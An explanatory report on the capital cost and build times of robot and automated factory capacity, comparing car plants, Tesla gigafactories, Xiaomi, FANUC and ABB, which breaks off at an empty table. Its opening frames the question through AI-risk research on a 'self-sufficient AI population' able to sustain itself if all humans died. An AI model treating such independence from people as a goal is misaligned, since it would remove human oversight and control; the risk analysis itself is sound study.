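# The capital cost of building robot and automated factory capacity

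## What is being priced: robots, factories and yearly capacity

The capital cost of robot and factory capacity is the up-front spending on buildings, machines and tooling needed before machines can do the physical work that people do now. It excludes wages and materials. The question is how large it would be for a whole industrial supply chain, from the mines to the finished robots, and how quickly output could grow once the money was available.

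Manufacturers and economists have ordinary reasons to ask what this capacity costs. People who study the risks of advanced AI also ask, because AI systems depend on chips, power stations and buildings that people make and repair. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organisation METR, proposed a milestone she called a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and physical plant that could keep reproducing themselves indefinitely if every human died. Robots would have to keep the power grid running, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and construct the buildings that house them. No such population exists. Cotra later wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector would cut its output by 100%. In farming, for example, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. The price of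 machines that could replace those people affects what an AI system could do alone, though price is only one of the obstacles.

### Cost and capacity in one invented plant

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a plant designed to make 100,000 robots a year, and sells each robot for $30,000. The $1 billion is the capital cost and the 100,000 is the planned capacity. Dividing the capital cost by the planned capacity gives a capital cost of $10,000 per unit of yearly capacity. That $10,000 pays for the ability to make one robot every year for as long as the plant lasts, so it is not the cost of a single robot.

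Depreciation is the value an asset loses each year through wear and obsolescence. If the company writes the plant off evenly over ten years, depreciation is $100 million a year, or $1,000 per robot at full output. Using ten years for the whole plant is a simplification, because machines need replacing long before buildings do. *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 series of posts by Damon Binder based on US government data, puts depreciation at 10–20% a year for equipment and only 2–4% for structures.

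The rest of the $30,000 might be $24,000 for parts and materials, $3,000 for wages, energy and other running costs, and $2,000 for profit and the return on the money invested. The $24,000 is the total of the bill of materials, the list of a product's parts with their costs. Published estimates of what a robot costs often include only this total and leave out assembly, overheads and profit.

Actual output is usually lower than planned capacity, especially during the ramp, when a new line is building up from its first units to its planned yearly output. If the invented plant makes 40,000 robots in its second year, depreciation is $2,500 per robot instead of $1,000. Real gaps can be much wider. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated that RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory in the United States, makes around 150–500 robots a year, compared with a stated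 target of 10,000.

Utilisation is actual output as a share of what the same equipment could produce, which depends on how many hours a week it is assumed to run. If the company planned for two shifts, or 80 hours a week, an output of 40,000 robots a year might be 40% of planned capacity. Running all 168 hours of the week, the same machines could in principle make 210,000, and 40,000 would be only 19% of that. *The AI industrial explosion* therefore uses four benchmarks, from current operation up to the full 168 hours. No factory reaches 168 hours, because equipment has to cool, cutting tools wear out and machines need maintenance. But robot workers would not need nights or weekends off, and each extra hour of operation spreads the cost of the same plant over more output.

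The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. At a 20% learning rate, the $30,000 robot would cost $24,000 after one doubling. The doubling time is how long output, or a stock of machines, takes to double.

### Buying a robot and building the plant

A company that buys one of these robots pays $30,000, which includes $1,000 towards the plant that made it. Adding $1 billion for the plant to the price of a million robots would therefore count the plant twice.

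A builder who starts from nothing pays in a different order. The $1 billion goes out before the first robot exists, and after that each robot comes at its running cost of $27,000. Over ten years of full output the builder gets a million robots for $28 billion, or $28,000 each, which is the buyer's price without the seller's $2,000. (This leaves out the cost of having money tied up during construction. *The AI industrial explosion* puts that at about 10% for a two-year wait when capital costs 5% a year.)

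A builder who needs robots quickly must spend more per robot at first. Producing 100,000 robots by the end of the first year of production takes $1 billion for the plant and $2.7 billion to run it, or $37,000 per robot, which is well above the retail price. The plant will last another nine years, so the money isn't wasted, but the builder must have it at the start.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) turned this into a rule in *The Industrial Explosion*. They multiply the share of a robot's price that pays for the factory by the ratio of the write-off period to the time in which the robot stock has to double. With a ten-year write-off and a one-year doubling time, the multiplier is ten, so the $1,000 share in the invented plant becomes $10,000, the same as the capital cost per unit of yearly capacity.

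Allowing for factory construction can change an estimate substantially. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the buyer's price and calculates that a humanoid robot at about $100,000 would return 200% a year and pay for itself in under six months. That calculation explicitly leaves out the time needed to build factories. Davidson and Hadshar started from the same price and got about five months, but their estimate rose to one to two years once they included new factories and the extra expense of building them fast. They then shortened it because they expected AI to take over the paid mental work that goes into making a robot.

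Davidson and Hadshar point out that the first waves of robots could come from plants that now make other things, and that new factories are needed only once those plants are full. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* also relies on converted car factories. The purchase price is therefore the right figure for a few thousand robots, but it is too low for enough robots to staff a supply chain, unless the builder can take over existing plants.

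### The layers behind a robot

The $24,000 parts bill has the same problem at the supplier level, because each part's price includes a share of the cost of another company's factory. Final assembly is the last of several layers of production. Parts makers supply it with motors, batteries, sensors and reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The parts makers need machine tools, such as lathes and grinding machines, to cut and shape metal. Every layer uses energy, along with steel, copper, aluminium and plastics, which in turn require mines, smelters and chemical works. Some industries also need their own products, since building a steel mill takes a great deal of steel and making machine tools requires other machine tools.

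Much of the capital needed to make robots may sit outside the assembly plant. Figures that Davidson and Hadshar took from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis allow a rough estimate. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, or about $2.10 of capital for each dollar of value added in a year. A robot's price is the sum of the value added at every layer of its supply chain. If all the layers behind the $30,000 robot had that average ratio, their plants together would cost about $62,000 per unit of yearly capacity, about six times the $10,000 for the assembly plant alone. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from manufacturing, while the chain also includes mines and power stations.

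The layers also run short at different production levels. Denain and Rivière calculated that assembling ten million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet of factory floor, at roughly the density of a car plant. But the world's current output of precision reducers would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought every one, and a budget for floor space would not include that constraint.

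Longer hours help some layers more than others. *The AI industrial explosion* puts American construction at about 40 hours a week and utilities at the equivalent of 140, so utilities have little room to run longer. Longer hours also save only on plant, because a robot needs the same weight of steel whether the mill runs one shift or three.

Economists trace these links with input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables list how much each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity aluminium producers buy and how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to model an economy with no human workers. Robots and computer chips made up a small fraction of that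 economy's total output. Most of the rest was machinery, materials, energy and factories, which suggests that most of the money would go to things other than the robots themselves.

It is hard to decide where a supply chain for robots ends. *The AI industrial explosion* puts private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, or about $34 trillion with the roads, water systems and public power that industry depends on. The chain would not need all of that, but it would need some of nearly every kind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the moderator Clara Collier said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile. If the chain needs something from that mine, a human or robot has to work there. Cotra guessed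 that tens of millions of people are necessary to sustain today's AI systems.

### Humanoids, industrial arms and single-purpose machines

A count of robots means little unless it specifies the type. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, and about 16,000 humanoids.

Industrial arms are the established kind of robot. In *Industrial robots*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, follows the international standard and defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. Factories were using five million of them in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The category excludes the gripper and the fixtures that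 hold the workpiece, as IEEE's *Industrial robots* explains, so an arm costs less than a working station.

Single-purpose machines do one job and cannot switch to another through new software, which is how IEEE distinguishes them from robots. A transfer machine that carries engine blocks from one drill to the next is an example. Such machines can make each piece very cheaply at high volume, but they can become nearly worthless when the product changes.

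A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with arms and a roughly human shape. The checklist in IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey* includes a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and either legs or wheels. The survey counts robots up to 140 cm tall separately from taller ones, which matters for costs because child-sized and full-size robots differ in price and in what they can lift. Totals for 2025 also vary by source. Denain and Rivière give 16,000, while the research firm Omdia counted 13,317 deliveries, according to All About Industries. Interact Analysis, another research firm, put production above 20,000, with only about a tenth in real-world use, according to Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*.

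Most estimates of the cost of replacing human labour use the humanoid robot as their unit, partly because it is easy to count. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) excludes robot arms, autonomous vehicles and specialised machines because its model needs individual units to compare with a human population. The better reason for using humanoids is that a capable one could replace a worker without anyone rebuilding the workplace, so the number of jobs converts directly into a number of robots.

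That conversion needs a replacement ratio, the number of full-time workers whose work one robot does. *The AI industrial explosion* assumes about four, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time worker works around 2,000 of them. Davidson and Hadshar assume six. They start with three because robots can work day and night, then double it because AI would direct each robot with the skill of the most productive workers. At a ratio of four, a $30,000 robot costs $7,500 per worker replaced. If the same robot did only half of one person's work, it would cost $60,000 per worker replaced.

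A robot also needs computing to control it. *The AI industrial explosion* prices this separately, at $425,000 for a server and its share of a data centre. On the paper's central assumption, one server could do the thinking of about 130 workers, which adds roughly $3,300 per worker. Both figures depend on an estimate of human brain performance that has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

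Humanoids are probably not the cheapest way to automate most work, and people who measure robot capacity in humanoids generally say so. Binder gives the example of delivery, where a self-driving van makes more sense than a humanoid driving an ordinary van. Davidson and Hadshar expect many humanoids at first, because today's equipment is designed for human operators, and then a shift to arrays of machines in less human shapes. In the IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025), the federation's president, Takayuki Ito, expects humanoids to complement existing types of robot, not replace them.

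Binder treats the humanoid as a conservative case because an estimate that counts only humanoids should be too high if cheaper machines can do much of the work. This holds only if a humanoid can do whatever the worker did. Lee doubts that current humanoids are close, citing their hands and the cost of repairing a machine that may break down after a week. He thinks that for most tasks a simpler, more durable robot already does 90% of the job, with a person beside it to set down the box of parts. If he is right, there is no price yet for a robot that fully replaces the worker, because neither current humanoids nor the simpler robots can do so.

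## What car plants and Tesla's gigafactories cost

Most estimates of a robot factory's cost start from car plants, because few humanoid factories of any size exist and carmakers announce what they spend. Denain and Rivière also consider car assembly mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other factory work. The announced sums are hard to compare, since one may cover only a building and an assembly line, while another includes battery cells or money that the company has only promised a local government.

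### Seven plants side by side

Tesla's Shanghai car plant is the most quoted example. According to China Daily's *Tesla's $7b Shanghai plant begins trial production*, Tesla planned to spend 16 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) on a first phase making 250,000 cars a year, and 50 billion yuan ($7.25 billion) in all for 500,000. The plant opened with less capacity than planned. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) lists 150,000 cars a year when the plant was ready for production, and capital spending of $915 million for the whole company in the first nine months of 2019. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) describes Shanghai as a completed $2 billion project, but Tesla almost certainly had not paid that much by the end of September 2019. If the entire $915 million had gone to Shanghai, the plant would have cost about $6,100 per car of yearly capacity. Unpaid bills and the land, which Tesla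 acquired in 2018, would raise that figure, while spending elsewhere would lower it.

Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, is the clearest recent Western case. Fortune (2025) put the car plant alone at $7.6 billion. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) gave $12.6 billion including its battery joint ventures, and an initial capacity of 300,000 vehicles a year. The group plans to reach 500,000, but that expansion comes out of a further $9 billion for its American plants, so dividing $7.6 billion by 500,000 would flatter the result. Suppliers announced another $2.5 billion for their own factories nearby. Adding the batteries and the suppliers brings the total to about $50,000 per vehicle of initial capacity, twice the figure for the car plant. (Some of those batteries and parts may go to other plants.)

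For Tesla's other sites, only promised or reported sums are available. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists capacity by site but gives capital spending only for the company as a whole. In 2014 Tesla announced a $5 billion battery plant in Nevada, to be built with partners, that would supply 500,000 cars a year. In 2020 it promised Travis County that it would invest at least $1.1 billion in its Texas plant, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, later spoke of more than $10 billion over time. Press reports put the cost of the Berlin plant at around €5 billion when it opened. Tesla has put a planned plant in Mexico, expected to cost about $10 billion, on indefinite hold.

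China Daily's *Shanghai substation powers up Lexus' EV production plans* (2026) puts the cost of a Lexus electric car factory, one of the newer Chinese plants, at 14.6 billion yuan ($2.14 billion). Toyota, which owns Lexus, announced that production would start in 2027, with an initial capacity of about 100,000 cars a year. Tesla has built a Shanghai plant for Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries for power grids. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) puts the plant's cost at 1.45 billion yuan ($200 million) and its capacity at up to 10,000 units a year.

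| Plant | Capital cost | Yearly capacity | Cost per unit of yearly capacity | Building time | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, first phase | $2.3bn, planned | 250,000 cars, planned | $9,300 | 9–10 months to trial production | Press, body, paint and assembly shops; share of battery building unclear |
| Tesla Shanghai, full plan | $7.25bn, planned | 500,000 cars, planned | $14,500 | 2–3 years, planned | Whole site |
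| Tesla Berlin | About $5.5bn, press reports | Over 375,000 cars, installed | About $15,000 | About 2 years to opening | No official breakdown |
| Tesla Texas | $1.1bn promised; later "over $10bn" | Over 375,000 vehicles, installed | No sound figure | Under 18 months to limited production | Undefined; the site also makes battery cells |
| Tesla Nevada | $5bn, promised with partners | Batteries for 500,000 cars, planned | $10,000 per car's batteries | Begun 2014, operating January 2016 | Battery cells and packs, no car bodies |
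| Hyundai Georgia | $7.6bn | 300,000 vehicles, initial | $25,300 | Just under 2 years to first car | Car plant only |
| Lexus Shanghai | $2.14bn | About 100,000 cars, initial | $21,400 | Production due 2027 | Cars and batteries |
| Tesla Shanghai Megapack | $200m | 10,000 Megapacks, planned | $20,000 per Megapack | About 9 months | Pack assembly from bought cells |

Tesla's plants run well below the capacities in the table. The company built 408,386 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 1.6 million, against installed capacity of at least 2.25 million. At that rate, the capital cost per car built is more than a third higher than the capital cost per car of capacity. Tesla named the supply of battery packs as the main limit on its vehicle output.

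Plants also expand after they open. Tesla's Shanghai plant now has an installed capacity of more than 950,000 cars a year, but dividing the first-phase cost by that number would understate the cost of capacity because Tesla kept spending on the site. That spending included a 1.2 billion yuan ($188 million) upgrade of the first-phase lines, according to InsideEVs.

### What the money buys

A complete car plant has four main shops. In the press shop, machines squeeze sheet metal between shaped dies to make doors, roofs and other panels. In the body shop, robot arms weld the panels into a shell. The paint shop washes the shell, coats it in several layers and bakes it in long ovens under filtered air. In final assembly, people do most of the work of fitting the wiring, glass, seats, battery and wheels. Each shop needs tooling, meaning the dies, fixtures and grippers that suit one model and become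 scrap when the design changes.

Carmakers rarely publish the cost of individual shops, but paint shops are an exception because they wear out before the rest of the plant. Ford is spending $1 billion on a new one at its Kentucky Truck Plant, where a vehicle leaves the line every 45 seconds (Revell, 2026, *Ford to invest $1B in Kentucky truck plant*). That pace gives 320,000 vehicles a year on an 80-hour week, or 480,000 on a 120-hour week. If the new shop can paint all of them, it costs roughly $2,100–3,100 per vehicle of yearly capacity. Toyota's new one-million-square-foot paint facility at Georgetown, also in Kentucky, is part of a $922 million investment (Fortune, 2024). Each company's investment is about as large as Tesla's total capital spending in nine months of 2019.

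A humanoid plant could do without most of this heavy equipment. A humanoid has no large welded shell, so its plant needs no press shop, body shop or car-sized paint ovens. It also doesn't need a gigapress, the giant casting machine that some carmakers now use to replace dozens of stamped parts with one piece of aluminium. A contributor to the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs* singles out the gigapress as a very expensive item that cars need and humanoids do not. The robot plant still needs a building, final assembly and some tooling. It also needs its own specialised equipment, such as fixtures for putting joints together, rigs that run each joint under load, and stations for calibrating cameras and force sensors.

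Removing the paint shop alone would not change the total much, because at Ford's price it is around a tenth of what Hyundai paid per vehicle of capacity. Removing the press and body shops as well should save considerably more, but none of these companies has published a cost breakdown that would show how much.

Whether the plant makes its own components matters more. Tesla's Nevada plan works out at about $143 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of yearly cell output, based on 35 million kWh of batteries for 500,000 cars. The Shanghai Megapack plant buys its cells and assembles them into packs. At 3,900 kWh per unit, its planned capacity cost about $5 per kWh, or $10 on the 20 million kWh a year that Tesla now lists as installed. The plants are a decade apart and in different countries, but that can't explain a gap of fourteen times or more. Making cells takes far more capital than assembling them into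 packs. A humanoid plant that buys finished actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move each joint, would look cheap for the same reason.

### Why Shanghai was cheaper

Tesla said in 2019 that its Shanghai factory cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its Model 3 production system in the United States. If Shanghai cost $6,100–9,300 per car of capacity, the American system cost about $17,000–27,000. Hyundai's plant in Georgia, at $25,300, falls within that range and cost around three to four times as much per car of capacity as Shanghai's first phase.

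Location explains only part of Shanghai's lower cost. In the same update, Tesla forecast that its new Model Y line at Fremont, California, would cost about 50% less per unit of capacity than the American Model 3 system, compared with 65% less for Shanghai. Tesla expected to achieve most of Shanghai's saving in California by designing a simpler line after an expensive first attempt, and it credited lessons from the Shanghai design for faster progress at Fremont. The comparison favors Fremont, because its line went into an existing site, while Shanghai was built on bare ground. It still suggests that a second factory of the same kind can be far cheaper than the first, which matters for robot makers that have not yet built one at scale.

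Some of China's advantage comes from supply chains that other companies have already built. Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai Gigafactory key to Tesla's global drive* puts the plant's share of local parts at over 95%, from more than 400 Chinese suppliers. In Georgia, Hyundai's suppliers had to invest $2.5 billion in new capacity, and Hyundai is planning a steel mill in the United States to supply the plant. A builder in Shanghai can avoid much of this spending, but only while existing suppliers have spare capacity, which a very large robot programme would soon use up.

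Government help also mattered, mostly to speed and financing. Ivan Su, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek in *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) that the quick land purchase and loans from state-owned banks pointed to Beijing's support, and that the short regulatory process had surprised him. Cheap loans reduce only the financing costs, while lower construction wages and locally made equipment reduce the price of the factory itself. Hyundai also built later, after construction prices had jumped in the early 2020s.

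Some car plants in China are expensive. The Lexus factory costs $21,400 per car of initial capacity, close to Hyundai's figure. That factory includes battery production. It also makes luxury cars in small numbers, so the high cost of equipment such as paint lines and presses is spread over few cars. Using $9,000 or less per car of capacity as the Chinese cost assumes high volume, a proven design and nearby suppliers.

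### How long Shanghai took

Sources give two building times for the Shanghai plant, 168 days and eight months. They cover different periods, and neither is exactly the time from groundbreaking to the first car.

The 168 days were the working days it took to get the factory's power supply connected. Monika (2019), in *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt*, cites the state news agency Xinhua for the figure, which runs from Tesla's application for the supply to the day electricity began to flow, 17 October 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Chinese Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply*, the grid company, State Grid, said the same job took six months. The text of the Bloomberg Businessweek article reports the 168 days correctly, but its subheading gives them as the time from permits to "a finished plant". A photo caption in Caixin Global (2021) also gives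 them as the time it took to build the factory. The mistake is easy to make, since 168 working days at five a week is nearly eight months.

Official dates suggest that Tesla's Shanghai factory took nine to ten months to go from groundbreaking to trial production, slightly longer than the eight months Denain and Rivière count. Construction began on 7 January 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. In Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), held in late October, Musk said that trial production had started that month and that construction had taken about ten months. Tesla employees received the first cars in December, nearly twelve months after groundbreaking.

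Tesla achieved this by overlapping jobs that builders often do in sequence. Machinery began to arrive in the second quarter of 2019, according to Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019), and crews installed the presses, paint shop and assembly line while others were still putting up the building. The build time doesn't cover the whole project, however. Tesla had signed the agreement in July 2018, fifteen months before trial production, and the power connection of October 2019 supplied only an eighth of what the full site would need.

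Tesla repeated this speed at its later Megapack plant, at least for a simpler product. Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* reports nine months from acquiring the land to the first unit, three months less than for the car plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that a Chinese robot factory would take 6–9 months if money is no object, and 10–12 months usually. The Shanghai evidence supports an estimate of nine or ten months, but not one of six.

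The estimate of two years or more for the West looks a little pessimistic. Hyundai took slightly less than two years to produce its first car, and Tesla began limited production in Texas within eighteen months of starting construction.

### Converting an old plant

A company can save time by starting with an existing car plant, which already has a building, a grid connection and a trained workforce. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full retool in the United States takes 6–10 months. Their example, now out of date, is Ford's assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they put at 8–10 months.

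*Ford’s Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation* (Kothari, 2025) reported that the plant was due to stop in mid-December 2025. According to Ford (2026), crews had stripped the building to an empty shell by February 2026. They sent away nearly 25,000 tons of scrap metal in 2,618 truckloads, then poured 230,000 square feet of concrete for new equipment to build an electric pickup, the Fathom. Ford expects prototypes with production parts in the first quarter of 2027 and trucks for customers later that year. *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* (Kothari, 2026) noted in a correction that Ford told a reporter in August that the conversion was complete, then added that work was still under way.

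Ford's Louisville conversion will take about 13–15 months from shutdown to prototypes, and longer to reach customers. That is only a few months faster than Tesla built its Texas factory from bare ground. An estimate of 6–10 months may be fair for a plant that keeps much of its equipment and switches to a similar model. Switching from cars to humanoids would be at least as drastic as the Louisville conversion, because almost none of the old machinery would be useful. Greater urgency could shorten the time, but Ford was not moving slowly.

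Converting an existing plant costs less than building a new one. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a building of three million square feet. Denain and Rivière give a density for car plants of about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, at which Ford's building could make about 300,000 vehicles a year. That works out to around $6,700 per vehicle of yearly capacity, about a quarter of Hyundai's cost. This is a rough estimate, since Ford's new layout fits more workers around each vehicle and should need less floor space. The $2 billion also excludes batteries, which bring Ford's total programme to $5 billion.

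The saving from converting an old plant depends on what the plant was. WardsAuto reports that Ford is putting another $2 billion into a former joint-venture battery plant in Kentucky to make a different kind of battery product. The building was nearly new, but the conversion cost as much as Louisville's, which makes sense if most of the money goes on equipment. A converted car plant also stops making cars. The $2 billion doesn't include that lost production, which would grow quickly if robot makers took over many plants at once.

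In China, Denain and Rivière see little advantage in conversion, because a new plant can go up in about the same time.

### How far a humanoid resembles a car

The robot's biggest advantage over a car is its lower mass. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* gives the weight of Tesla's humanoid as about 75 kg, roughly a fifteenth that of a car sold at the robot's target price of $20,000. Lighter products need smaller cranes and conveyors, thinner floors and less storage, and two people can lift a humanoid without a machine. The difference in battery size is even greater. A humanoid with a 2 kWh pack would need under $300 of cell-manufacturing capacity like that at Tesla's Nevada plant, compared with $10,000 for a car.

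Precision parts, by contrast, raise the capital cost. Denain and Rivière count 20–40 reducers in a typical humanoid, while an electric car usually has one or two reduction gearboxes. The robot's reducers need micrometre tolerances, which require good grinding machines and careful inspection, but not the clean rooms of a chip factory. If the robot maker can't find suppliers and has to make the reducers itself, the capital cost per robot could rise by much more than the robot's light weight saves.

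Humanoids also take more assembly work than cars, at least for now. Agility Robotics plans 500 staff at RoboFab for a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, or 20 robots per worker. Hyundai expects 8,500 jobs at its Georgia plant, which at 500,000 vehicles a year is about 59 per worker. A humanoid would take about three times as much labour as a car, or five times if RoboFab reaches only the 60% of its target that Denain and Rivière think realistic. RoboFab is a small, early factory, and large ones should need fewer people per robot. Humanoids have many small joints, each with its own motor, wiring and sensors, which are fiddly to put together. Doing more of this work by hand mainly adds to the wage bill and floor space, because a bench and a torque wrench are cheap. Automating it would raise capital cost, and yearly design changes would make the tooling expensive to write off.

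These differences leave a wide range of possible costs for a humanoid plant. If capital cost scaled with the product's mass, a plant at Hyundai's prices would cost about $1,700 per robot of yearly capacity. If it scaled with floor space, the figure would be about $28,000, because Denain and Rivière expect a humanoid plant to make 0.09 robots a year per square foot, slightly fewer than a car plant makes cars. Tesla is planning for something closer to the first case. It has designed its initial Optimus line to make a million robots a year, replacing car lines at Fremont that had a capacity of 90,000 in 2019. For final assembly from bought parts, the lower half of the range seems more likely at high volume, since the plant wouldn't need the heaviest and most expensive shops of a car plant.

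## Factories that run with almost no workers

Car plants still employ thousands of people, mostly in final assembly. The cost of a factory that had replaced its workers with robots would show directly what it takes to replace them. Press reports describe a few factories that seem to run without workers, but the assembly plants among them still employ many people, and the halls that do run without workers mostly make parts.

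### What counts as lights-out

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that runs for long periods with no workers on the floor. Testing a claim that a factory runs this way requires knowing which steps run unattended and how many hours pass before someone must come in.

Companies usually publish an automation rate instead, roughly the share of the work that machines do. A factory with a high rate can still be far from lights-out. If one step in twenty on a line needs a person, the line has an automation rate of 95%, but somebody has to be there whenever it runs. The steps that still need people are typically inspection, loading parts, repairs, and changeovers, in which technicians reset the line for a different product.

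### Xiaomi's phone and car plants

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, appliances and cars, began mass production at a phone plant in Beijing's Changping district in July 2024. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* gives a cost of 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) and a capacity of 10 million phones a year on 11 lines. The cost works out to $33 per phone of yearly capacity.

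Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, reported about 220 workers on one 310-metre line and an overall automation rate of 81%. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* said that no humans work on the lines, but this seems to come from Xiaomi's claim of 100% automation for certain "key" processes. Workers load components into the machines that populate the circuit boards and move assembled phones to the packing equipment, according to Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*. They also inspect phones, deal with faults and, according to Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, clean camera lenses under a microscope.

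The plant does save a lot of labour. Schmidt cites Xiaomi's figures, in which a conventional line makes 300 phones an hour with 450 employees and Xiaomi's plant makes 600 with 220. If those are the people on shift at any one time, labour per phone falls from 90 minutes to 22, and making ten million phones a year would take about 1,800 full-time workers instead of 7,500.

The six seconds in the headlines is the gap between one finished phone and the next on a single line. Each phone goes through more than 200 steps, so making one takes far longer. Two lines running nonstop at that pace would make 10 million phones a year, so most of the 11 lines must be slower, idle for much of the day or doing other work.

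Xiaomi's car plant, also in Beijing, is less automated on the assembly line, the stage that matters most for labour. *Inside Xiaomi's EV Factory* (Nepori, 2024) reports that the body shop is 91% automated and that machines check every large casting with laser scanners and 28 X-ray images. The assembly line has only 39 robots. The whole plant has about 1,000 robots and two shifts of 1,000 people each, according to KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*. A car comes off the line every 76 seconds, so each car takes about 21 hours of human work.

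Xiaomi sold 256,000 of its first model in a year, or 128 for each of the 2,000 workers. That is about twice as many per worker as Hyundai plans in Georgia, though Hyundai's job count may include more support staff. Sales were also well above the 150,000 cars a year that Xiaomi planned for the first phase, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi to Base EV Unit's HQ, First Car Plant in Beijing*. Xiaomi did not disclose the investment, so the cost per car can't be calculated reliably. TechNode's *Xiaomi secures land to expand EV manufacturing plant in Beijing* (2025) reported that a second phase raises planned capacity to 300,000.

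Xiaomi also has an appliance plant in Wuhan that makes an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds with "very few" workers and engineers, according to All About Industries. Without a headcount, it is hard to judge how few that is.

### FANUC's unattended machine shops

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial arms and machine tools, has the best claim to lights-out production. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) repeats a description of a factory floor the size of a football field where robots were more or less reproducing themselves, with perhaps four people present.

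The machine shops run with almost no workers. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a 40,000-square-metre plant, opened in 2018, that cuts metal parts for robots. It has 13 groups of machines, each with four to six machine tools and the same number of robots to load them. A robot picks rough castings out of a bin, a camera finds the part's position, and driverless carts take it to cleaning and measurement. If the camera fails to find a part, the system tries again without stopping the line. Small stoppages matter a great deal because nobody is there at night to clear a jam.

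How long the machines can run alone is less certain. *Direct input and output system*, a journal article based on an interview with the engineer who designed FANUC's material handling, describes a system for 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. Industrial Automation India repeats the 30 days as a maximum and notes that people still do maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* mentions only "long hours, including nights and weekends". The machines probably run alone for a night or a weekend in normal use, with 30 days as the design limit.

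The degree of automation varies more in assembly. Robots carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive a motor, but workers and robots together assemble the spindles of FANUC's small machining centres and the heavy parts of its moulding machines. FANUC says finished robots are transported and tested automatically, but it doesn't describe their assembly as unmanned. At Tsukuba, automating visual inspection and screw checking was still an unsolved problem.

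It also took FANUC 22 years and four designs to refine its automated production of robot controller cabinets, which are sheet-metal boxes and about as easy to make as any factory product. The first cabinet plant, in 2000, was FANUC's first attempt at full automation. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, it handled parts inefficiently and suffered from minor stoppages. FANUC redesigned the process for new buildings in 2011 and 2016, then refitted the first building in 2022 to run compact equipment with minimal staff. The refitted building has 40% more capacity than the 2016 one.

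### What a plant for industrial arms costs

The most useful benchmark for robot-making capacity is a Shanghai factory built by the Swiss company ABB. In 2018 ABB announced that it would spend $150 million on the plant to make around 100,000 robot arms a year, the South China Morning Post reported. Those figures come to about $1,500 per arm of yearly capacity, far less than any car plant's cost per car. Production was due to start by the end of 2020, but the factory opened in December 2022. ABB calls it fully automated, but also says that people work beside the robots and share tasks with them.

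ABB probably makes far fewer than 100,000 arms there. Foreign brands installed about 159,000 arms in China in 2025, so to reach 100,000, ABB would have had to supply nearly two-thirds of those or export many arms to the rest of Asia. At half the planned output, the capital cost would be $3,000 per arm.

Other plants have higher figures, mainly because they include more of the supply chain. KUKA, a German robot maker under Chinese ownership, planned to spend 800 million yuan (about $124 million) on the second phase of its site at Shunde, in southern China. Foshan News' *Midea and KUKA worked to build an intelligent manufacturing technological park* (2021) put the site's expected output that year at 14,000 arms. Yicai Global's *Robots Build Robots at Kuka's Guangdong Facility, Producing One Every Half Hour* reported that output later reached about 30,000. If the second phase accounts for the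 whole increase, it cost about $7,700 per extra arm. The site can also make reducers, motors and controllers.

| Plant | Capital cost | What the sum covers | Yearly capacity | Cost per arm of yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
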